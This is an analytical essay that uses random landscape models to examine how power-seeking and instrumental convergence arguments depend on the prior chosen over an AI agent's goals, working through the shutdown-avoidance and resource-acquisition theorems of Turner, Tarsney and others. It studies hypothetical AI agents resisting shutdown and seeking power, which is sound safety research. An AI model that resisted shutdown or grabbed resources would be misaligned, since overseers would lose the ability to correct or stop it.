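# Random landscape theory and the choice of prior over goals in power-seeking arguments

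## What is a prior over goals, and what is a random landscape?

Random landscape theory studies functions that take random values on very large spaces. It developed in statistical physics and evolutionary biology, where researchers use such functions to model glasses and the fitness of organisms. An argument in AI safety, which has much the same mathematical form, is that an agent with almost any goal does better with more power than with less, so a capable AI system with an unknown goal will probably seek power. The phrase "almost any goal" presupposes a probability distribution over goals, and whether the argument succeeds can depend on which distribution is used. Landscape theorists have worked out in detail how the properties of a random function depend on the way it is drawn, and their results offer a way to check which parts of the argument depend on a particular choice of distribution.

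Suppose an agent with an unknown goal has two possible actions. One leads to a single outcome that the agent can't change afterwards, usually shutdown in such examples. The other leaves a thousand different outcomes open, and the agent can later bring about whichever it likes best. If each of the 1,001 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and there are no ties for first place, the agent prefers the second action with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. But suppose the thousand outcomes differ only in the position of some grains of sand, and the agent doesn't care about sand under any goal it might have. The thousand outcomes then count as one, and if that one is as likely to be better than shutdown as worse, the probability falls to a half, even though only the assumption about goals has changed.

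### Goals, priors and reachable sets

In the standard model, a goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an action's results are uncertain, the agent calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. An outcome can be anything the goal assigns a number to, such as the final state of the world or the world's whole history. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assigns the numbers to complete ways the world might be, so a goal can reflect anything an agent could care about.

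A prior over goals is a probability distribution over utility functions. It represents what an observer believes about the agent's goal before watching the agent act. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that a "randomly generated" goal is meant to express ignorance, and that ignorance gives no reason to favor one outcome over another. If a goal assigns utility 0.9 to one outcome and 0.2 to another, the goal with those two numbers swapped should be just as probable. A prior that stays the same under all such swaps is called exchangeable.

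An exchangeable prior need not be independent. An independent prior is an exchangeable prior in which learning one outcome's value gives no information about another's. Suppose instead that the agent assigns 1 to exactly one outcome and 0 to all the others, and that every outcome is equally likely to be the one assigned 1. This prior is exchangeable, but anyone who learns that a given outcome has the value 1 also learns that every other outcome has the value 0. Tarsney deliberately does not assume independence, on the ground that ignorance alone does not justify it.

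It is harder to say whether ignorance justifies exchangeability, because the answer depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, as the grains of sand example shows. Replying online to readers of a draft, Gallow identified the spreading of probabilities over desires as the step to object to, and asked which distribution critics would use instead. The challenge is fair, because a critic who finds the even-handed prior arbitrary still needs some prior to say whether power-seeking is likely.

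The last ingredient is the reachable set, which contains the outcomes still available to the agent after a given action. Strictly, an agent in an uncertain world chooses among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney adds that, with some idealisation, the agent could have obtained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

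If survival keeps every option that destruction offers and adds more, then survival is at least as good under every goal, and no prior is needed to show this. A prior is needed to say how often the extra options are strictly better, or to compare actions that each close off something the other leaves open. In the opening example, the single outcome is not among the thousand, so the conclusion depends entirely on the prior. Tarsney expects most real choices to involve trade-offs of this kind.

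### The instrumental convergence thesis

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means serve a wide range of final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will resist being unplugged. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with "almost all goals".

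The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

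Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis allows a wide range of goals but doesn't assign them probabilities. Bostrom says it concerns what is logically possible, not what is easy in practice, and he thinks it is probably easier to build a machine that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He also describes two ways to predict an agent's behaviour from knowledge of where its goals came from. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or it may have inherited its motives from a human brain that someone copied into software. He appeals to convergence for cases where such knowledge is missing.

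By using the word "implying", Bostrom runs together two claims, that power, resources and the rest would help with most goals and that most agents would pursue them. Gallow illustrates the gap between these claims with a billionaire's fortune, which would help most people achieve their ends, but which most people sensibly do not try to get because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same line between what he calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

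Most goals can favour a larger set of outcomes without favouring it by much. Suppose each outcome has an independent value, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an agent can either choose from ten outcomes or acquire control over a thousand others. The best of the thousand beats the best of the ten with probability 1,000/1,010, so 99% of goals favour the larger set. But the average gain is small, because the best of ten averages 0.909 and the best of a thousand averages 0.999. If acquiring control reduces the value the agent obtains by 0.1, only about 34% of goals still make it worthwhile. The 99% figure would hold under any exchangeable prior without ties, but the 34% figure depends on the uniform distribution and could be much higher under a prior that occasionally produced enormous values.

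One of the main disagreements is about how large the costs of acquisition would be. Bostrom expects them to fall steeply for a technologically mature agent without rivals, because once it has built and launched one self-replicating probe, further expansion costs almost nothing and even a slight benefit would justify it. He grants that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find acquisition worthwhile. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so a claim that costs will be low is already a claim about the agent's desires. This seems logically right, but it shows only that an assumption about costs belongs in the prior, not that the costs will be high.

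The same treatment applies to the bank robbery. If outcomes are whole histories, then "rich after a robbery" and "rich after honest work" are different outcomes, and an agent with Thorstad's scruples gives the first a low value. The apparent objection to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it is useful then becomes a question about how much probability the prior gives to goals that include such scruples.

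### Landscapes

A landscape is a space of configurations, each with a value and a set of neighbours. The idea comes from the biologist Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) describes the modern version. Each configuration is a genotype, written as a string of symbols, and its value is its fitness, typically the organism's average number of offspring. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at one position. With twenty positions and two symbols, there are 1,048,576 genotypes, and each has only twenty neighbours.

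A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a local optimum, or peak. The fittest genotype is the global optimum. Wright thought that real landscapes had so many local peaks that an evolving population would have trouble reaching the highest one. Ronald Fisher, another founder of evolutionary theory, disagreed. He thought peaks should be rare in spaces with many dimensions, because a genotype there has more neighbours and must be fitter than all of them. Physicists study the same problem with energy in place of fitness, and look for the configuration with the lowest energy. Below, higher values are always better.

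*High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) explains why physicists draw a landscape's values at random, even though the real values, such as an organism's fitness, are matters of fact. The interactions among a system's many components vary in strength and sign, and are often too complicated to write down or to infer from measurements. Physicists therefore model the interactions as random variables and look for typical properties, meaning those whose probability approaches 1 as the number of components grows. Such a property holds for nearly every draw, so one can predict it without knowing the exact interactions.

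Biologists also use a random landscape as a baseline. *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* uses the landscape with completely unrelated fitness values as a null model, because biologists expect closely related organisms to have somewhat similar fitness. Pahujani and Krug call the idea that every mutation replaces an organism's fitness with a new random number "bizarre", and go on to models with more structure. One of these is the NK model, in which each feature's contribution to fitness depends on several other features. *Optimisation strategies for directed evolution without sequencing* describes the NK model as a parameterised distribution over functions.

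### From landscapes to goals

A prior over goals, like a random landscape, is a distribution over functions, in this case functions from outcomes to numbers. *The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm* (Ros and Fyodorov, 2022) includes utility functions in economics in its list of rugged landscapes, though only in passing.

| In a landscape | In the argument about power |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Outcome |
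| Value of a configuration | Utility of an outcome |
| One random landscape | One goal drawn from the prior |
| Rule for drawing landscapes | Prior over goals |
| Restricting the configurations | Losing control, so that fewer outcomes are reachable |

Four statistics of a random landscape bear on whether agents would seek power. The most familiar is the location of the best outcome. The 99.9% in the opening example describes location, because it is the share of goals whose best outcome remains reachable after one action but not the other. A second statistic, the value of the best outcome, determines how much an agent would give up or risk to keep more outcomes within reach.

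The number of local optima matters for an agent that cannot jump directly to its favourite outcome. Suppose the agent improves the world one small change at a time and stops when no single change helps. It will reach its favourite outcome if the landscape has only one local optimum, but if there are many, it may stop at a much worse outcome, and the options it worked to preserve may be worth little to it in practice.

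The remaining statistic is how much the best outcomes of different goals resemble one another. Physicists measure resemblance between configurations by their overlap, which for two-valued features is the fraction on which the configurations agree minus the fraction on which they differ. Two outcomes that agree on 75 features out of 100 therefore have an overlap of 0.5. Two goals drawn separately from an exchangeable prior will typically have best outcomes with an overlap near zero, like any two outcomes picked at random. Agents with such goals could all want control but use it for unrelated ends. If the prior favours outcomes close to some special configuration, as in the tilted landscapes that Ros and Fyodorov discuss, the best outcomes can resemble one another, and whether control is worth having then depends on which actions keep the region around that configuration reachable.

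The dictionary is an analogy, and each step of it needs testing. Landscape models usually describe systems that move locally, while the argument about power usually concerns an agent that plans ahead and selects the best outcome it can reach. The number of local optima may be irrelevant to such an agent. Real-world actions lead to probability distributions over outcomes, so removing a configuration only roughly models losing control. Physicists can also compare a random model's predictions with measurements of an actual glass, and biologists have begun to measure fitness landscapes directly, but a prior that expresses ignorance about an agent's goal isn't based on any comparable sample. A property that is typical under that prior is typical of real agents only if the process that produces their goals resembles drawing from the prior.

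## What do the power-seeking theorems assume about goals?

The best-known theorems about power-seeking don't assume a particular prior over goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in final form in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues take a goal, shuffle its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals make it best to keep options open. Turning that count into a probability requires a further assumption about how likely each goal is, and much of the disagreement about the theorems is over that assumption.

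### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). The world is in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with a low γ cares mostly about the near future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In this setting the agent's goal is its reward function, and the outcomes it assigns values to are states.

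Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a prior on reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total the agent can get starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s*, and E is the average over the prior. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't control that reward. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

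POWER ranks every pair of states once a prior over goals is chosen, but the ranking can change with the prior. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so the POWER of shutdown is the average of one draw, or 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is the average of the better of two draws, or 2/3. But under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the goal "reward 1 in shutdown, 0 elsewhere", shutdown has the greatest POWER of any state.

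An action can also lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a position from which the agent can settle in any of three states, while another leads directly to a position from which it can settle in only two of them. Under the uniform prior, these positions have POWER 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. Yet two thirds of goals favour the second action, because their best state is one of the two that both actions can reach, and the first action takes a longer route to it.

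### Counting shuffled goals

A goal's orbit contains every goal made by shuffling its values among the outcomes. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour one action over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many goals favour the first action as favour the second.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can go on to reach either a cherry or an apple. A goal with the values 10, 5 and 0 has six members in its orbit:

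| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The proof for this case is short. If a goal gives death the strictly highest value, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, so the agent turns right. Swapping again restores the original goal, so two different goals can't turn into the same one. Each goal that favours death therefore has its own partner that favours survival, and no orbit can contain more goals that favour death than goals that favour survival. Swapping death with the apple instead gives a second, different partner, in which the apple is best, so the ratio of goals that favour survival to goals that favour death is at least two to one.

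With *n* outcomes on the side of survival, the same argument gives at least *n* to one. Turner's follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, extends this to a more general rule. If survival allows an agent to do *n* times as many things as death does, survival is optimal for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of every orbit. In the opening example, the rule again gives 1,000/1,001, whatever values are being shuffled.

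Turner and colleagues swap whole sets of futures in the general theorem. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose that exchanging some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available after action B into one available after action A, so that the options after A contain a copy of the options after B. If the agent can also reach the states that follow A and B only by taking A or B, then in every orbit A is optimal at least as often as B. The detour example fails this last condition because the two actions lead to some of the same states.

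Exact copies are hard to find when γ is below 1, because the patterns must match in their timing as well as their states. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result. Only the patterns these agents can settle into matter, and for any given state, most goals make it optimal not to settle there. A robot can pass through a spot where it could have stayed forever, but it can't leave shutdown, so under most goals it has to avoid shutdown altogether. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to choose shutdown as any other single next state.

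The theorems therefore cover shutdown fairly well, at least in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They don't cover taking resources from other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to do this, but write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad objects that resistance to shutdown matters mainly for whether humans could stop an agent that already wanted to disempower them, and isn't itself a reason to expect an agent to want that.

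### From a count to a probability

A count over an orbit becomes a probability if the prior gives every member of the orbit the same weight. A prior that does this for all orbits is exchangeable, so the theorem applies to every exchangeable prior. Exchangeability is a much weaker assumption than uniformity.

It is still an assumption. Suppose an observer assigns 45% probability to each of the two goals in the table that make death best, and divides the remaining 10% among the other four. Four of the six goals still favour survival, but the probability of survival is 10%.

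Turner and colleagues' theorem holds for every prior, including one concentrated on a single known goal, because its conclusion is about most shuffled versions of that prior. If an agent is known to want shutdown, the theorem implies only that most shuffled versions of its goal would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others, and later point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Whether equal weights are justified depends on where goals come from, which isn't part of the model.

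### Tarsney's three conditions

Tarsney puts the assumption into the prior itself. His agent moves through a finite decision tree and has a utility function over three or more final outcomes, with no discounting. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. The prior must meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric, which is his word for exchangeable.
- It is regular: any region of the space of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, so the prior doesn't rule out any kind of goal in advance.
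- It is almost surely non-uniform, meaning that goals which value all outcomes equally have probability zero. An agent with such a goal would have nothing to pursue.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Given a choice between more and less power, an agent with a random goal may be at least as likely to choose more (weak convergence), strictly more likely (strict), or certain to, except with probability zero (absolute). The claim has to hold for every prior that meets the conditions, and an agent that is indifferent chooses at random. Which strength applies depends on what "more power" means:

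| Sense in which A gives more power than B | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority: A offers every lottery that B offers, and every small variation on each | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion: after a relabelling of outcomes, A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: after a relabelling of outcomes, A offers every lottery that B offers, and every small variation on each | Strict |

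When A includes B, A is at least as good as B for every goal, as in the earlier case of survival. Each extra lottery in A is also strictly better than anything in B for some region of goals, and regularity gives that region positive probability. Free information is an example of power in this sense, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Its set of lotteries can therefore grow but not shrink.

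Interiority is the only one of the four that gives certainty. If a goal values some outcome above another, A contains a lottery strictly better than anything in B, because A includes every small variation on B's best lottery and the agent can move a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one. This works for every goal except complete indifference, so the prior only has to exclude indifference and doesn't need to be symmetric.

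But the gain may be very small. Suppose that B gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, and that A also lets the agent move one percentage point of probability between any two of them. An agent that values the outcomes at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 expects 0.533 from B and 0.540 from A. To have A, it would accept at most about a 2% risk of ending up with its worst outcome. Interiority is also a demanding condition. A lottery that gives some outcome zero probability can't lie in the interior, because one of its small variations would need a negative probability. This rules out any option that leads to one outcome for certain. Since most real choices involve trade-offs, Tarsney thinks they will rarely if ever satisfy either inclusion or interiority.

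Permuted inclusion is meant for those cases, and it is close to the condition that Turner and colleagues use. A choice between a thousand outcomes and one different outcome satisfies it. But Tarsney found that permuted inclusion guarantees only weak convergence. In his counterexample, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Relabelling the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But an agent goes up if it values the first outcome above the second and down if it values the second above the first, and these two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it. Adding options to a set makes an agent more likely to choose from it only if, under some goals, the agent switches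 from the alternative to the larger set.

Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A *boost* lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other nine at 1 gets 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost. A prior over agents of either type can be exchangeable. Neither prior is regular, but regular priors can come arbitrarily close to them, so exchangeability and regularity don't determine which option a random agent will choose.

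POWER does rank the veto and the boost, because it uses a specific prior. If the ten values are independent and uniform, an agent can expect 0.568 from the boost and 0.545 from the veto, averaged over goals. But this ranking depends on an assumption about how common very good and very bad outcomes are, in addition to ignorance about which outcomes they are.

The gaps in the ranking matter less near the top. Whatever an agent's goal, no situation is better for it than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most informative about agents with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. He thinks it may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things.

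### Agents that don't optimise

Both frameworks so far assume that the agent finds the best option, but real trained systems often don't. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. They treat decision-making as a function that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. The function is retargetable from set A to set B if a single shuffling turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

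The swapping proof then works as before, because it needs only that swapping the values changes the choice, not that the agent chooses the best outcome. An agent that picks the worst outcome is retargetable too, and so is a learning algorithm that tries actions at random for long enough and then repeats whichever gave the highest reward. A procedure that always picks death, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. If *n* different shufflings each redirect the agent from A to B, and never produce the same parameter twice, then parameters that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least *n* to one in every orbit.

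Whether an algorithm is retargetable depends partly on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects treasure from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing video games, isn't good enough at exploring to get out of the first room, so rewards for things in other rooms can't affect what it learns. Changing which treasures are worth most can send a better explorer elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

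Retargetability still requires a prior, but over parameters instead of goals, and the result can depend on which parameters one shuffles. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless he climbs down the ladder. If the parameter gives a value to each *move*, four fifths of an orbit favour some move other than the ladder. If it gives a value to each final *outcome*, most of the orbit favours the ladder, since survival makes many more outcomes possible. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less concerning and less useful in practice. This is plausible, but it's a judgement about how people will direct AI systems and doesn't follow from the theorem. In 2023 Turner added a note to the scaling post calling it correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", on the grounds that reward functions aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal.

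### The no-free-lunch theorems

Researchers who study search algorithms start from the same symmetry and reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that no method is better than any other. Wolpert and Macready published the original no-free-lunch theorem in 1997, and *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives its most general form. A search algorithm tests points from a finite set one at a time, without repetition, and can use the values found so far to choose the next point. All such algorithms perform equally well after any given number of tests when performance is averaged over all possible functions from points to values, so an algorithm that moves towards high values does no better on average than one that moves away from them.

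Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that this holds for a smaller class of equally likely functions if, and only if, the class is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every shuffled version of each of its functions. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives the intuition. Even knowing exactly how many untested points have each value would not show where those values are, because every arrangement would be equally likely.

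Igel and Toussaint then dropped the requirement that all functions be equally likely. They proved that all algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that are shufflings of each other have the same probability. For functions with finitely many values, this condition is exactly the definition of an exchangeable prior. Functions that are not shufflings of each other can have different probabilities.

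The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose there are 1,001 points, one of which is best. Under an exchangeable prior, testing any ten points finds the best one with probability 10/1,001, and testing any thousand finds it with probability 1,000/1,001, so the probability depends only on how many points are tested. The no-free-lunch theorem compares algorithms after the same number of tests, so shuffling can turn one algorithm's points into another's. The power-seeking theorems compare reachable sets of different sizes, which shuffling can't make equal. The asymmetry comes from the environment, which gives the agent more outcomes after one action than after another, while the prior treats all outcomes alike.

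The theorems about optimal policies also assume that the agent knows which reachable outcome is best, which limits the power-seeking result. If the agent could test only ten outcomes and had to choose one of those, then under an exchangeable prior it would do just as well on average with ten outcomes available as with a thousand. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem in an appendix. One room has two outcomes, each reached by half the actions. Another has three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. The second room has more POWER, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never discover the two hidden outcomes, so for practical purposes it has more power in the first.

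### How special is an exchangeable class?

In the earlier paper *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint counted the classes of functions that are closed under permutation. With four points and two possible values there are 16 functions, which form five orbits according to how many points have the higher value. A closed class must contain all or none of each orbit, so 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 non-empty classes are closed. With eight points, there are 511 closed classes out of roughly 10⁷⁷.

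Igel and Toussaint also explain why classes that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed. Suppose four outcomes lie in a row and have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that neighbours differ by 1. Shuffling can produce 0, 3, 1, 2, where the worst outcome is next to the best. A class that contains the original goal but limits the difference between neighbours to 2 can't contain this shuffled version, so it isn't closed. Any limit on the difference between neighbours has this effect if it is smaller than the largest difference between any two values in a single goal. So does a limit on the number of local optima, if it excludes the most rugged arrangements of the values. An observer who believes an agent will value similar outcomes similarly therefore can't use an exchangeable prior over those outcomes. Thorstad exploits this in the "Dreamland" example, which replaces the single shutdown state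 with a large network of harmless and nearly identical states.

Losing closure only makes it possible for one method to beat another. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) compared all 24 orders of testing four points. The orders performed equally on average over the full set of 16 two-valued functions. On new test sets built by adding and subtracting those functions, some orders did better than others, and which ones did better depended on the set. Similarly, a non-exchangeable prior over goals could make power-seeking more likely or less likely than the orbit count suggests.

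The rarity of closed classes is weaker evidence against exchangeable priors than it looks. Igel and Toussaint say that a class F will almost certainly fail to be closed "if F is chosen uniformly". But nobody chooses a class of functions at random. The class of all functions is closed, and it is the obvious choice for someone who claims to know nothing. Treating a count of classes as a probability uses the same reasoning as counting goals in an orbit and concluding that an agent will probably resist shutdown. The argument from steepness is better because it relies on a property that real goals may well have.

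## What follows if every outcome gets an independent random value?

If someone claims to know nothing about an agent's goal, the simplest prior draws each outcome's value independently from the same distribution. Physicists and biologists arrived at this random landscape separately. It is simple enough that one can calculate how often an agent would prefer more options and how much it would risk to get them. The frequency is the same for every continuous distribution of values, but the amount of risk varies enormously from one distribution to another.

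### The random energy model and the House of Cards

The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced the random energy model in 1980 as a simplified spin glass that he could solve exactly. A spin glass has many two-valued variables with random interactions between them. Derrida showed that the energies of different configurations become independent as the number of variables in each interaction goes to infinity. With *N* variables there are 2^*N* configurations, and the model draws each one's energy independently from a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to *N*.

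If the variance is *N*, the expected number of configurations with a value above *xN* is roughly 2^*N* × e^(−*x*²*N*/2). For large *N*, this number is enormous if *x* is below √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, and practically zero if *x* is above it. The best value is therefore close to 1.18*N* in nearly every draw, although which configuration has it varies.

Derrida's model also covers imperfect choice. Physicists usually study a system that occupies each configuration with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β is high when the temperature is low. This can describe an agent that favours better outcomes but doesn't reliably find the best. If β is below 1.18, the probability is spread over an enormous number of configurations with values near β*N*. Above 1.18 the system freezes, and a few configurations near the top receive most of the probability.

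The equivalent model in biology is the House of Cards model, which John Kingman proposed in 1978. A mutant's fitness is drawn independently of its parent's, as if each mutation knocked down the house of cards that evolution had built. Biologists use this as a null model. If a genotype has 20 positions with two possible values each, it is fitter than all 20 of its neighbours with probability 1/21, so the landscape has about 49,900 local optima on average. If fitness is normally distributed, a randomly chosen local optimum is 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, while the best genotype is about 4.87 above it. An agent limited to small steps could therefore end up about three standard deviations short of the best outcome.

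### Where the best outcome lies

Suppose an agent must choose between two sets of outcomes, A and B, that have no members in common. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of outcomes in them, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an outcome's value is at most *x*. All the outcomes in A are at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*)^*a*, and the same holds for B with *b* in place of *a*. Writing *u* for *F*(*x*), the probability that the best outcome lies in B is

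∫₀¹ *u*^*a* × *b* *u*^(*b* − 1) d*u* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The probability that the highest-valued outcome is in B does not depend on the distribution *F*, so it is the same for uniform, normal and very heavy-tailed values. With ten outcomes in A and a million in B, this probability is 99.999%.

The result doesn't need independence, since any exchangeable prior without ties makes each of the *a* + *b* outcomes equally likely to be the best. The same symmetry applies to the imperfect agent, so if B contains 90% of all configurations, an observer who doesn't know the goal should assign a 90% probability to the agent choosing from B, whatever β is. With a low β and a large system, the agent chooses from B about 90% of the time under nearly every goal, whereas with a very high β, about 90% of goals lead it to choose from B almost every time.

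Ties in value can make the formula useless. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Then under 99.9% of goals, at least one of the ten outcomes in A is worth 1, and an agent with such a goal gains nothing from the other million outcomes.

### How much the extra outcomes are worth

An agent that prefers B might still refuse to risk anything for it. Suppose the agent has ten outcomes available for certain but can attempt to gain control over a separate million. With probability *p* the attempt fails and leaves it with one outcome picked at random. On average over goals, the attempt is worthwhile if *p* is below

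(best of a million − best of ten)/(best of a million − average outcome),

where each term is an average over the prior. This threshold depends heavily on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls off:

| Distribution of values | Average outcome | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000,000 | Risk worth running, on average | Goals that would accept a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
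| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.909 | nearly 1 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 4.86 | 0.68 | 92% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2.93 | 14.4 | 0.86 | 99.5% |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 2 | 5.7 | about 1,770 | 0.998 | over 99.99% |

The best of *n* uniform draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so ten options bring the agent close to the maximum. The best of *n* exponential draws averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows by about 2.3 each time the number of options increases tenfold. The best of *n* normal draws grows more slowly. Under the Pareto distribution, the probability that a value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², and the best of *n* draws averages about √(π*n*), so ten times as many options make the best one about three times as good.

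Under all four priors, the best outcome is in the larger set with probability 99.999%. But an agent whose goal is drawn from the uniform prior would typically refuse a coin flip to get the million options, while one with a goal from the Pareto prior would typically try for them even if failure were nearly certain. The argument that a random agent would take great risks for control therefore depends on the prior's tail as well as the number of options.

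The averages in the table also assume that different goals share a common scale of utility. Multiplying all of a goal's values by 1,000 changes none of the agent's choices but gives the goal 1,000 times as much weight in an average. Suppose 99% of goals have uniform values and 1% have Pareto values. The risk worth running on average is then 0.98, although only about one in 800 of the uniform goals would accept it. Dividing all the Pareto values by 1,000 changes no agent's behavior but lowers the average to 0.21.

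The last column of the table avoids this problem by considering each goal separately. An agent accepts a 50% risk if its best outcome among the ten is at most halfway from an average outcome to its best among the million. Rescaling the goal doesn't change that comparison. The effect of the tail is just as strong in this column, so it doesn't come from the choice of scale.

### Gallow's random desires

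Gallow applies much the same model to desires. His outcomes are whole worlds, and an observer's probabilities for their values must satisfy three conditions:

- The expected value is the same for every world.
- The values are symmetric around that expectation, so a world is as likely to exceed it by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- The values of different worlds are independent. Commenters on a draft objected that similar worlds should have similar values.

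These conditions are looser than the prior behind the counting formula in that some worlds can have more widely spread values than others, so the prior need not be exchangeable. But the symmetry condition is stricter and rules out the exponential and Pareto distributions. Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's own choice, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

Proposition 3 in the paper states that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This holds even if one act has a certain result and the other is a complicated gamble. The proof is that the difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent symmetric variables, so it is symmetric around zero.

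The symmetry condition is essential here. Suppose values are drawn from an exponential distribution, and the agent chooses between one certain outcome and a fifty-fifty gamble on two others. It prefers the certain outcome with probability 4/9, because the gamble has two chances to include an extremely good outcome and no outcome is extremely bad.

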